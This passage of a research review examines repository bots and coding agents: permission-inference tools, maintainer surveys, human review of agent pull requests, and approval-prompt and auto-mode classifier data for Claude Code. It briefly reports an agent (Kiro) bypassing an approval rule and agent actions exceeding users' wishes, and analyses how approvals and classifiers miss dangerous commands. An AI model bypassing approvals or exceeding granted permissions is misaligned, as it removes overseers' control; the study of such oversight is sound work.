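Maintainers who want to grant an action only the permissions it needs may not be able to find out what those are. Unlike GitHub Apps, actions don't declare their permissions for approval. Palo Alto Networks found no central list of the permissions actions require and noted that action developers rarely publish them. Even a published list might not fit every workflow, because an action's needs can depend on what starts the workflow. The changed-files action, which attackers compromised in March 2025, needs read access to pull requests when a pull request starts the workflow but no permissions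 when a push does.

The last cause is the risk of breaking something. GitHub explains that a maintainer who reduces a token's permissions can easily miss one the workflow needs, especially if the workflow combines several actions. Some steps run only when an earlier one succeeds or fails, so a permission may appear unnecessary in every ordinary run but be essential when something goes wrong. Maintainers therefore have much the same reason to keep a permission they may not need as administrators have to accept an app's request for a new one.

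### Why tools disagree about what a workflow needs

Several tools try to work out the necessary permissions automatically. Static tools such as PiPER and Cosseter (presented at a security conference in 2026) read an action's source code without running it. Runtime tools record what happens while a workflow runs. GitHub's Monitor, for example, routes a workflow's traffic through a local proxy and records which permissions its requests to GitHub require. A companion tool, Advisor, combines the results of several runs.

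A static tool looks for every permission that an action's code could use, while a runtime tool finds those it did use during the recorded runs. Suppose an action opens a pull request only if an earlier step has changed some files. A static tool will list write access to pull requests, but a runtime tool will omit it if no files changed during the recorded runs. A maintainer who follows the static tool may therefore grant a permission that the workflow never uses, while one who follows the runtime tool may find that the workflow fails the first time a file changes.

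Static tools also make mistakes unrelated to which path a run takes. The Granite team compared its runtime observations with Cosseter's results and StepSecurity's knowledge base. Across the 39 jobs, it had 178 cases of an action used in a particular job.

| Compared with what Granite observed | Cosseter | StepSecurity |
|---|---|---|
| No data on the action | 132 | 55 |
| Same permissions | 33 | 105 |
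| Extra permissions | 10 | 8 |
| Missing permissions | 3 | 7 |
| Both extra and missing permissions | 0 | 3 |

In six of the ten cases where Cosseter listed extra permissions, the action uploaded files using a separate token, so it didn't need the listed permission. In the other four, the permission was for code that didn't run.

Cosseter's three omissions are more serious, because a maintainer who relied on its results would have broken those jobs. Two of the actions pushed code by starting Git as a separate program, so the tool detected a command but no request to GitHub. The third made its request through a helper function. PiPER also relies on source code and may miss requests like these. If it does, fewer than half of the popular actions really leave the repository alone.

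Runtime tools can disagree about which permissions the same job uses. Granite and GitHub's Advisor both produced results for 30 jobs. They agreed on 27 after the Granite team excluded reads of public data, which Advisor ignores. In the other three, Advisor missed a permission that the job had used. Two uploaded packaged software to a GitHub address that Advisor doesn't monitor. The third ran an action inside a container, an isolated environment whose traffic didn't pass through Advisor's proxy.

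All these comparisons use Granite's observations as the reference point, but those observations, too, cover only what happened during the runs. They can also include too much, because any permission an action misuses while Granite is recording appears on the proposed list. The team therefore tells developers to record only trusted versions of actions and to review the results.

A correct list of permissions can also go out of date. GitHub says maintainers can stop using Monitor and Advisor once they have applied the recommendations, and can add permissions later if the workflow needs them. But this procedure doesn't include a later check for permissions the workflow no longer uses.

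## What maintainers think of bots and how much autonomy they want

Excess permissions usually last until a maintainer removes them, so it matters what maintainers notice about their bots. When researchers ask people about problems with bots, they most often complain that bots interrupt them.

### Noise and other complaints

*The Power of Bots* (Wessel, de Souza and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 205 contributors, who propose changes to projects, and 23 maintainers. One open question was about the problems of using bots on pull requests. *The Inconvenient Side of Software Bots on Pull Requests* (Wessel and Steinmacher, 2020) reports that several contributors complained that bots gave poor feedback. Others said that bots cluttered the discussion or that they couldn't find out how to use the bots. The third most common complaint among contributors was that bots took wrong actions, such as closing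 a pull request that someone was still working on.

Contributors outnumbered maintainers by about nine to one, so the survey reveals little about the people who install bots and grant their permissions. For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people, 18 of whom maintained projects that used bots. They recruited some through Twitter and others by emailing people from projects with at least three bots, so the interviewees knew bots well.

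Twelve of the 21 interviewees complained about noise, which Wessel and colleagues define as bot behaviour that disrupts communication between maintainers and contributors. Eight objected to how often or when bots acted, five to long messages, and four to actions nobody had asked for. One described a project with 30 bots, each posting comments on its own schedule. As notifications pile up, people lose track of the conversation, and one interviewee reported missing important comments from humans.

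Whether someone finds a bot noisy depends partly on their experience. A detailed message may help a newcomer but annoy a maintainer who already knows the project's rules. Ten interviewees later checked this account of noise and agreed with it, so it fairly summarizes their experience, but 21 interviews can't show how common the complaint is among maintainers.

Wessel and colleagues identified 25 challenges in all. The table lists most of the others, with the number of interviewees who raised each.

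| Subject | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Bots that alter people's work or send unrequested changes (5), bots that pose as people (4), malicious bots (2), biased bots (2) |
| Communication | Having to know about other technology to use the bot (4), unclear feedback (3), no guidance on what to do next (2) |
| Expectations | Inflexible rules (4), intimidated newcomers (3), the strangeness of talking to a bot (2) |
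| Adoption | Dealing with bot failures (5), adapting the configuration to the project (4), finding a suitable bot (3), monitoring bots (3) |
| Development | Hosting a bot (4), building complex bots (4), GitHub's limits on what bots can do (2) and how they communicate (2) |

### Whether permissions came up

None of the challenges that Wessel and colleagues describe is about bots having more access than they need. The closest is the worry that malicious bots might do harm, such as by merging a pull request that introduces a vulnerability. The five interviewees who called bots intrusive objected to the bots' behavior rather than to their unused capabilities. The two who mentioned GitHub's limits on bots' actions wanted bots to be able to do more.

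Maintainers may still be concerned about permissions. The research question was about interaction on pull requests, and the interviews covered people's experience with bots, the main challenges and possible solutions. Interviewees were free to bring up permissions, but none of those topics prompted them to. A maintainer might be alarmed to learn that a labelling bot can push code, but not think to mention it in a conversation about pull requests.

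Still, people in open interviews can raise subjects that the researchers didn't plan to discuss. Erlenhov, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development*, interviewed 21 practitioners, mostly from large companies. They had no question about trust at first, but added one because so many interviewees raised the subject. If interviewees had been thinking about permissions as much as trust, some would probably have raised them too.

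For these interviewees, trust mostly meant confidence that a bot would do its task correctly. Most were comfortable letting a bot restart a server or rerun a test, but some were sceptical of bots that change code. One interviewee would trust bots with most tasks if the project had thorough tests. Tests can catch a bad change, but they don't show what else the bot has permission to change.

Another interviewee valued a bot for its access. When away from the office and unable to get through the company's firewall, this engineer could ask the bot for a screenshot of the data and start diagnosing a fault. The interviewee described this only as a convenience, but unless such a bot checks who is asking, anyone who can message it could get the same data.

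Later research also concentrated on noise. For *Bots for Pull Requests* (2022), Wessel, Abdellatif and colleagues asked 32 practitioners to help design a bot that would mediate between people and other bots. They gave participants four scenarios, about newcomers, interruptions, too much information, and unexpected bugs or spam. All four came from the findings on noise, so noise is prominent in this literature partly because researchers chose to follow up on it.

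### What developers count as a bot

People also disagree about what a bot is, which affects how they answer questions about bots. Erlenhov and colleagues surveyed 111 software professionals, 60 of whom had used bots. They described variations of 11 tools and asked how far each one counted as a bot. From the interviews and survey, they distinguished three views:

- A bot is a tool that people talk to, for example in a chat program. This view fitted 48% of the bot users best.
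- A bot is a tool that does a task on its own, without someone having to start it. This fitted 19%.
- A bot is an unusually clever or adaptable tool. This fitted 13%.

The remaining 20% fit none of the three. Erlenhov and colleagues recruited participants through their own network and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Dependabot is their example of the second view, which fewer than a fifth of the bot users held, so a general question about bots may produce many answers about chat tools. Respondents were also more likely to see a standalone tool as a bot than one that was part of an existing system. Maintainers asked about bots might not think of workflows at all, although workflows made most of the automated contributions in the NumFOCUS census.

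### Should a bot wait for someone to ask?

In *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues (2023) studied how independently developers want bots to act. They began by interviewing 12 people from four open-source communities: seven from FOSSASIA, three from Coala, and one each from ROS and RTEMS. The interviewees talked most about the tasks bots perform but reacted most strongly to bots' manner and autonomy. One said that if a bot rejected a newcomer's first contribution, the newcomer would feel like leaving the project. Two said that having a contribution accepted would be less enjoyable if a bot did it.

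Ghorbani and colleagues then surveyed 56 people: 30 students at the University of Victoria and 26 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Only ten had interacted with bots before, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of maintainers who run bots every day.

Each participant read four short fictional scenarios, called vignettes, each showing two versions of a pull request discussion side by side. Two of the vignettes tested autonomy, using a bot that writes a patch (a small code change). The bot acted unprompted in the "proactive" version and at a developer's request in the "reactive" version. Participants chose the version they preferred, or neither, and explained why. The other two vignettes compared friendly wording with purely factual wording.

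Ghorbani and colleagues also compared participants by how often they used GitHub. They called those who used it more than once a month experienced. Adding up the choices in the two autonomy vignettes gives:

| Participants | Preferred reactive | Preferred proactive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 62 (55%) | 34 (30%) | 16 (14%) |
| 20 experienced users | 18 (45%) | 19 (48%) | 3 (8%) |
| 36 others | 44 (61%) | 15 (21%) | 13 (18%) |

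In the study by Ghorbani and colleagues, experienced users were evenly divided between more autonomous bots and bots that wait, while the others clearly preferred bots that wait. The paper concludes that experienced developers tend to prefer more autonomous bots, which is a stronger claim than the counts support.

The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Ghorbani and colleagues report no standardised effect size, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Experienced users chose the proactive bot 27 percentage points more often than the others did, and their odds of choosing it over the reactive bot were about three times as high. But each person chose twice, so the 112 choices provide less independent information than choices from 112 different people would.

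"Experience" here means little more than frequent use of GitHub. Ghorbani and colleagues found no effect of prior experience with bots on the preference for autonomy. Adding years of programming, experience with bots and pull request activity to their model also did not improve its predictions of people's choices.

Even if the difference between the groups is real, it doesn't show that people come to want more autonomous bots as they gain experience. The survey compared different people at one time. People who like automation may use GitHub more, and those who dislike it may stop using it. Frequent users may also work on projects with better tests, where a bot's mistakes do less damage. To find out whether experience changes preferences, researchers would have to survey the same people again after they had gained experience, and compare them with people who hadn't.

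*Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that ran a code-tidying bot for 41 days in a project with 11 students. After 11 days, the two students who had dealt with the bot wanted a limit on its pull requests. By the end, both thought it should suggest as many improvements as it could find. Preferences can therefore shift within weeks, but two students' views on how often a bot should act are not evidence of a general trend.

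In Ghorbani and colleagues' survey, autonomy concerned only who starts an action. A reactive bot needs the same permissions as a proactive one to write the same patch, and it typically keeps them while it waits. Someone who prefers reactive bots may therefore still be comfortable giving them broad access.

### Where developers want the final say

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked whether AI may act without a developer's approval. They emailed a survey to 8,000 developers at Microsoft and kept the answers of 448. For each of up to three areas of their work, the developers described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle and why.

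Choudhuri and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,535 answers about particular tasks by the most autonomy the developer would accept. Two researchers coded a sample by hand and agreed closely with the models. The scale has five levels:

1. AI plays no part.
2. AI makes suggestions, but the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only once the developer approves it.
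4. AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
5. AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

In 74% of the answers, the developer wouldn't go beyond level 3, the highest level that requires their approval. In 10%, the developer would go up to level 4, which still gives them a veto, and in 16% they accepted level 5, which doesn't. So in most of the answers where developers gave up the requirement for approval, they also gave up the veto.

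Developers set different limits for different tasks, and their reasons varied too.

| Task | What developers typically accepted | Their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring and sensitive conversations with clients | Often no AI at all | Human relationships and judgment matter |
| System design and project planning | Suggestions | Mistakes have large consequences and are expensive to reverse |
| Code review and security checks before a merge | AI does the work, with human approval | The work requires knowledge of the context, and some feel responsible for what they approve |
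| Writing code | AI does the work, with human approval | They want to steer the result, and some enjoy programming too much to give it up |
| Generating tests and scanning for security problems | AI does the work, sometimes without approval | The work is routine |

Developers were less willing to let AI produce work for which they felt accountable, or make decisions in tasks they saw as part of their professional identity. But the odds that they would let AI decide without approval rose by 20% for each standard deviation increase in how demanding they found a task. One participant loved coding but would hand it over because there was too much to do. Maintainers with heavy workloads might also be willing to stop checking an agent's decisions, though the survey didn't cover open-source projects.

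These effects were small. Everything Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of task, explained about 7% of the variation in the level of autonomy people accepted. Much of the rest came from consistent differences between individuals.

Developers with more experience of AI tools accepted more autonomy, while years of software development made no detectable difference. As in Ghorbani and colleagues' survey, the direction of the effect is unclear. Using AI may make people comfortable with it, or they may use it more because they were already comfortable. The participants all worked at one company with a strongly pro-AI culture, and Choudhuri and colleagues excluded respondents who reported no AI experience. Open-source maintainers might therefore accept a different level of autonomy.

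A developer may want to approve everything an agent does without having limited its permissions to match. If the agent's token lets it merge changes and no other control stops it, the approval requirement is only an instruction, which the agent may not follow. Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed an approval rule in this way.

### Do annoyances get more attention than unused permissions?

These studies suggest a possible explanation for permission creep: maintainers deal with bots that annoy them but don't notice permissions that cause no trouble.

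There is fairly good evidence that maintainers act when bots annoy them. Six of the people Wessel and colleagues interviewed described ways of coping with noise, such as changing a bot's settings, and one team redesigned its bot after contributors complained. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* reports that noise was also one of the factors developers raised when discussing whether to adopt or remove bots that update dependencies.

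Maintainers often reduce noise from bots without eliminating it. Some stop watching the repository, which spares them the notifications but leaves the bot running. They then see less of what the bot does, so they may be slower to notice if it misuses its permissions.

The evidence that unused permissions go unnoticed is less direct. Unlike a noisy bot, an unused permission produces no comments or notifications that would alert a maintainer. Even visible bot activity can go unattended. In a study by Wyrich and colleagues, few students felt responsible for reviewing the bot's pull requests, and most said that someone should have been put in charge of them. A team like this probably wouldn't check a bot's permissions without being told to.

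However, some maintainers limit permissions even when a bot hasn't annoyed them, as a minority did in Huang and Lin's sample. Of the explanations that Ghorbani and colleagues' participants gave, 71 concerned whether the bot or a human was in control, and only four were complaints about noise. People who value control might well restrict a bot's permissions if they saw what those permissions allowed.

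Maintainers may also know about unneeded permissions and keep them for fear of breaking something. In a repository's settings, a permission that nobody has noticed looks the same as one that a maintainer has decided to tolerate. The difference matters because a reminder could lead maintainers to remove a permission they had overlooked, but probably not one they had chosen to keep.

The surveys and interviews described here can't separate the two explanations, because they recorded people's opinions and their reactions to fictional scenarios, but not the permissions their own bots had. Researchers could instead show a random half of a group of maintainers which permissions their bots hadn't used, then see whether that half removed more unused permissions than the other half did. They could also ask maintainers who kept the permissions why they did so, and compare how long noisy settings and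 unneeded permissions last in the same projects.

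## How far human review limits bots and agents

Most developers in the Microsoft survey wanted to approve AI's work before it takes effect. But approval limits an agent only if people look at what they are approving and refuse what they shouldn't accept. Records of merges and permission prompts provide some direct evidence of whether they do.

### Three decisions that people call approval

Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to fix a failing test. Before the agent starts, the maintainer gives it a token with write access to the project's code. While working, the agent asks to run a command that downloads a package, and the maintainer agrees. The agent then opens a pull request, which the maintainer merges. The maintainer gave three approvals, and each was a chance to prevent different kinds of harm.

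| Decision | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a standing permission | Every action that needs the permission, even when nobody is watching | Harmful use of a permission that the task does need |
| Approving a single action | One particular command, before it runs | Actions that an earlier approval already covers, and harm that the person doesn't recognise |
| Merging a change | Faulty or malicious code, before it reaches the main branch | Anything the agent did before it opened the pull request |

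If the downloaded package sent a password to a stranger, refusing to merge the pull request wouldn't get the password back. The agent's token also has write access to code, so the maintainer controls the merge only if the project's settings require a review.

People also make these decisions at very different rates. A maintainer may grant a permission once and not think about it again for a year, but answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Researchers know much more about merges and prompts than about grants, because GitHub's public event log doesn't record grants.

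### How maintainers treated pull requests from bots

In 2021, before coding agents became common, Wyrich and colleagues reported that maintainers merged about 73% of pull requests from people but only 37% of those from bots. Maintainers also took longer to respond to bots, even though the bots' changes were smaller on average. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) summarises other research with similar results and attributes many of the rejections to false alarms, fixes that broke easily and the volume of pull requests.

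A low merge rate doesn't prove that maintainers reviewed bots carefully. If a maintainer ignores a version update until a newer one replaces it, the older one counts as rejected even if nobody read it.

Other bots help with review, for example by reporting how much of the code the tests cover. In 2020, Wessel and colleagues studied 1,194 projects that had adopted code review bots. After adoption, the projects merged more pull requests each month and people commented less. The bots may have supplied information that people used to ask each other for, or people may have begun to review the code less closely. Much of the research on agents is ambiguous in the same way.

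### How often people review agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence on agents comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built from public GitHub activity up to August 1, 2025. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It also includes comments, reviews and commits for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. The agents and their reviewers' habits may have changed a good deal since August 2025.

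*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review, by human or machine, for 61.4% of the curated pull requests. Agents were the only reviewers of another 22.7%, so 84% had no recorded human review. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. Some later work wrongly cites the 61.4% as the share without human review.

The 84% figure includes pull requests that nobody merged, so it doesn't measure how many of the agents' changes entered projects unseen. It also counts pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read the change and accepted it silently. It may miss some formal approvals too. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. The dataset stores 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on specific lines of code in separate tables. If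 the analysis left those out, it understates how much people reviewed.

How often people take part also depends heavily on which repositories are counted. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the 9,616 from agents and 30.8% of the 5,574 from humans. In the other repositories, people took part in only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. The low overall rate for agents therefore seems to reflect how those other projects work more than a tendency to accept agents' work without review.

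Even in the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Excluding these and commands to other automation, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. Those counts still include remarks such as "thanks", so they are a poor measure of how closely anyone read the code.

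*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at merged pull requests over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. AIDev's snapshot therefore probably makes current practice look worse than it is.

The developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agent pull requests, and the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. When no one else reviews the change, the developer can catch the agent's mistakes, but nobody checks the developer's own judgment.

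Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which oversight weakened over time, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less. Both trends could be real, since a project might start looking at every agent pull request while its reviewers spend less effort on each one.

### Why newcomers using AI seem to get less review

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added human pull requests from the same repositories and period to the curated AIDev data. They separated pull requests that an agent opened under its own account from those a person opened after working with an agent. They also checked whether each person had written any of the code that existed just before the repository's first AI-assisted pull request. The table covers merged pull requests and leaves out a small group of people who had written a little of the code.

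| Who opened the pull request | Number merged | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% | 2.4 days |
| Person using an agent, major code owner | 4,953 | 61% | 1.0 day |
| Person using an agent, no earlier code | 13,618 | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Person without an agent, major code owner | 54,261 | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Person without an agent, no earlier code | 80,396 | 23% | 3.7 days |

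Without an agent, people new to the code waited longer than its main owners. With an agent, they waited about four hours on average, and most got no feedback. On its face, this means projects scrutinized newcomers the least.

But many of these people may not have been strangers. Gao and colleagues measured code ownership only once, before AI-assisted work began in the repository, so someone who joined a young project soon afterwards and became its main developer would still count as having no earlier code. Outsiders also need someone with write access to merge their pull requests. A four-hour average with almost no comments suggests that many of them already had that access and merged their own work.

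A few projects may also account for much of the result. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) selected 19,403 merged pull requests from the same curated data, limited to five programming languages. One repository, mochilang/mochi, supplied 39.3% of them, and two repositories together supplied 57.5%. One team's habits could therefore dominate any average that counts every pull request equally.

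The full AIDev dataset probably includes many personal projects, since it covers 116,211 repositories but only 72,189 developers. In a project with one developer, the person who asked the agent for a change is the only person who could review it. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues write that the curated subset removes single-author repositories, so this is less of a problem for studies that use it.

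Some of the difference between 2% (the table's first row) and 87% comes from whose account opened the pull request. A comment from the developer who requested the work counts as feedback from another person if the agent opened the pull request under its own account, but not if the developer opened it. To test whether newcomers really get less scrutiny, researchers could give every repository equal weight and include only authors who lack permission to merge.

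### What reviewers reject and what they let through

Reviewers rejected 37% of the 9,799 closed agent pull requests that Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* All of the pull requests had human comments and came from projects with at least 500 stars. The researchers then read 353 of the rejected pull requests and 364 of the merged ones.

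They found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test, in 36% of the rejections. Another 31% were related to the project's workflow, for example because the change duplicated someone else's. The remaining 33% had no visible reason. In 15% of the merged pull requests, a reviewer asked for revisions or added commits. Another 79% were merged without either, and the rest were unclear. The 79% doesn't measure carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also merge a good change as it stands.

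Reviewers asked for revisions or added commits in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, but in only one of 167 from Codex. Peralta and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the practices of the projects that use each agent. Some developers may also have inspected the change in the agent's own interface before the pull request existed, and that review would not be recorded on GitHub.

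Other studies suggest that people sometimes scrutinize agents' work more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related agent pull requests. Maintainers merged these less often than other agent pull requests and took longer over them. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of riskier changes, though a long wait may also mean that nobody felt qualified to decide.

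Some projects also use agents to review code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68% of those with only human reviewers. Authors or maintainers abandoned 35% of the first group and 22% of the second. The comparison can't show whether the agents' comments led to better decisions, because people may have chosen to review the more promising changes.

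Counting the merged pull requests that later need a fix tests review more directly. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one, came within 30 days of it and changed at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers labelled a sample, and a language model with similar accuracy classified the rest. Over the same period, 3.7% of 2,012 merged agent pull requests and 2.3% of 4,063 human ones needed a fix. When the researchers compared only changes within the same repository, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

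So reviewers probably let through more faults from agents than from people, although such faults were uncommon in both groups. Lighter review could explain the difference, but agents may also have submitted more faulty code in the first place or worked on tasks where mistakes were more likely. The measure only counts faults that someone noticed within a month, so it would miss a security hole that stayed hidden.

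### What a 97% approval rate can mean

An agent on a developer's computer may ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high rate might mean that users click without reading, or that nearly all the requests are reasonable. Let *b* be the share of prompts that a user should refuse, *c* the share of those bad prompts that the user catches, and *f* the share of good prompts that the user refuses anyway. Then:

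Approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

Suppose that two users never refuse a good prompt, so *f* is zero. For the first user, 3% of prompts are bad, and the user catches them all. For the second, 20% are bad, and the user catches 15% of those. Both approve 97% of their prompts, but the second user lets through 17 bad actions per 100 prompts.

Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests reflexive clicking, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Those rejections show that users don't agree to everything, but a user might reject a plan just because they prefer another design, while a request to run the tests gives them little to object to.

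To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know *b* and *c*. They could estimate *b* by having experts label a random sample of real prompts without seeing the users' answers, and *c* by planting prompts known to be dangerous. Response times would also help, since someone who approves a long command within half a second probably hasn't read it.

Anthropic has run a version of the planted test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

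This is strong evidence that people can miss dangerous commands, but *c* may be higher in ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but part of it may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had a product to promote as an alternative to manual approval.

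The testers' result doesn't fit easily with the 97% approval rate. If real users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would imply that 22% of all prompts were dangerous, which is hard to believe of routine coding. Real users must either pay more attention than the testers did or refuse many harmless requests, perhaps because they want the agent to do something different. The most likely explanation is that most prompts are reasonable and that users would still miss many of the few that aren't.

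### When people stop approving each action

Claude Code users can also let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The difference may reflect who the users are rather than how much experience they have, as in the surveys of developers' preferences. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time was an unusually heavy user.

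Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some increase would occur anyway, because users who no longer get prompts can object only by interrupting. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting can stop only later commands, so it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

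Other users keep the prompts but save rules that let certain commands run without one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed any command. Many more allowed anything run through Python or Node, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a program run through either one can do almost anything the user can.

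A saved rule turns the approval of one action into a standing permission. Someone who gets tired of approving a test script may allow every Python program, and the rule will still apply when the agent later runs one that deletes files. An agent's permissions can grow this way without any change to its GitHub token. But the figures don't show how many of the rules users still needed, which was also true of the saved approvals that Zhang and colleagues studied.

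In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, as the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now makes decisions that users used to make. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the planted test. In the March evaluation, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review major changes to production systems themselves.

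Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't make people safe but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands. Willison doubts that any such check could catch an agent that installs a malicious package by following a project's test instructions, and instead favours running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The decision to grant a permission would then matter more than any later approval.

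## How repository bots fail

Limiting bots' permissions in advance could prevent some of the harmful actions that human reviewers miss. Shihab, Wagner and colleagues (2022) called for techniques to ensure that bots request only the minimum permissions. How much harm this would prevent depends on why bots fail. Some do their task badly, some apply a flawed rule, some let outsiders misuse their authority, and some have their credentials stolen.

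### Bots that do their task badly

Greenkeeper, which shut down in 2020, checked for new versions of the libraries JavaScript projects used. Projects often declare a range of versions they accept automatically. When a new version fell within that range, Greenkeeper put it on a separate branch and waited for the project's tests to run. If the tests failed, it opened an issue (an entry in the project's public list of problems) to warn the maintainers.

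Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, collected 93,196 of these issues from 9,632 projects. In a typical project, Greenkeeper opened about half of all issues from its first warning onwards. The share was 41.7% in projects with at least the median number of issues. Across all projects combined, it was 14%, partly because that figure includes issues opened before the projects adopted the bot.

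Many of the warnings were wrong. People commented on only 9.3% of Greenkeeper's issues, and about a fifth of their comments called the issue a false alarm, for example because the tests passed on a second try. Greenkeeper's follow-up checks suggest that false alarms were more common than that. After opening an issue, Greenkeeper usually reran the tests with the library's previous version. The project's main branch already used that version, so the tests should have passed, but they did in only 32% of attempts.

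In 51,720 issues, more than half of the total, the tests also failed with the old version, so something else was wrong with the project. Rombaut and colleagues read the logs for 381 of these issues and found causes such as breaches of the project's style rules, missing files and network errors. Some of the new versions may also have been faulty, so the 51,720 issues may not all have been false alarms, but Greenkeeper had little basis for blaming the library.

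Greenkeeper needed write access to code to create its branches and write access to issues to post its warnings. Removing either permission would have stopped the false alarms, but it would also have stopped the service. Rombaut and colleagues instead recommend that such bots distinguish faulty updates from problems the project already had.

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied about 540,000 Dependabot pull requests in 1,823 projects and surveyed 131 developers. Maintainers merged over 70% of the pull requests, typically within about four hours. That merge rate is roughly twice what Wyrich and colleagues found for bots in general. However, the study included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, so it left out projects that installed the bot and ignored it.

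In 613 JavaScript projects, the average library was 49 days behind its latest version when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days behind three months later. The delay had fallen by about as much in the three months before adoption, so Dependabot may not have caused all of the improvement. However, He et al. did find a sharp drop at the time of adoption when they modeled the delay.

The main complaint was again about volume. In the survey, 31% agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, while 47% disagreed. Projects that changed the limit on open pull requests after their first 90 days lowered it more often than they raised it. 206 projects (11.3%) dropped Dependabot. Only 27 recorded why, and nine of those mentioned too many notifications. About two thirds of the 206 switched to another way of automating updates.

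A narrower token wouldn't have reduced the noise, because Dependabot has to open a pull request to propose an update. Changing its settings can help more. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a setting that delays and batches updates, so maintainers have fewer pull requests to sort through. Evidence on how projects use it is still limited.

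GitHub refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot, saying that malicious libraries could then spread without a maintainer seeing them. Some projects added their own automerge tools, which merged about 8% of the pull requests that He and colleagues studied. GitHub later changed how workflows triggered by Dependabot pull requests run, which could stop these tools from working in public repositories. Several projects abandoned Dependabot partly because of this. Restricting automation may therefore lead maintainers to switch tools without making them review more.

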